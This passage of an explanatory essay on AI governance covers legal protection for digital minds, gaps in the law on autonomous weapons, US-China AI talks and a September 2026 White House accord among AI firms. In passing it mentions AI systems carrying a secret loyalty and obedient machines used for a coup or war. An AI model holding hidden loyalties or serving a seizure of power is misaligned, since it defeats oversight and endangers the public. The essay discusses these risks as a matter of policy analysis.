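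Legal protection for digital minds would address the harm that indifferent governments might do. The law could forbid states to create minds that might suffer, require painless designs once such designs exist, and cover military projects as well as companies. It could also affect the values that developers give to AI. Sotala and Gloor worry that a superintelligence might care only about humans, or about minds similar enough to theirs, and so neglect every other mind it creates.

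Concern for digital minds could also make them more useful as hostages. A country that protected digital minds would therefore need a policy for responding to threats against them, or it might reward the first government that built a computer system to torture them. If only a few countries protected digital minds, the work could move to places without such laws, as strict labour laws can push factories abroad. The countries with protections might therefore also have to ban imports of the results.

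### Where policy stood in October 2026

International humanitarian law already binds armed forces, whatever weapons they use. Commanders must not deliberately attack civilians or torture prisoners, and ordering a machine to do it is no defence. But states wrote these rules for wars in which people make the decisions, and the rules do not stop a government from replacing its soldiers with machines. The European Union's AI Act is also binding, but it exempts systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which include most of the systems a government would need for a coup or a war.

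No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. In 2023 its members asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement in time for the review conference due in November 2026. They did not decide whether the agreement would be binding. Members make decisions by consensus, so a single government can block it.

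In 1995 the convention's members agreed to a binding ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely. A similar ban on autonomous weapons will be much harder to get, because many armies now see these weapons as essential, whereas blinding lasers had limited military value.

Supporters of a treaty have also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, so any government can ignore them, including those that voted against.

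The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to limit it and neither has promised to slow down. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the two governments would hold regular discussions, and the United States also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange is due by November. An incident channel could keep an accident from becoming a war, one of the main fears about automated rivals, but it would not let either side inspect the other's projects.

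On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These resemble some of the safeguards in Forethought's report, and an auditor with full access might find a secret loyalty. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It also applies only to the companies that build AI, not to the officials who use it, so it would not prevent a president from ordering obedient machines for the army.
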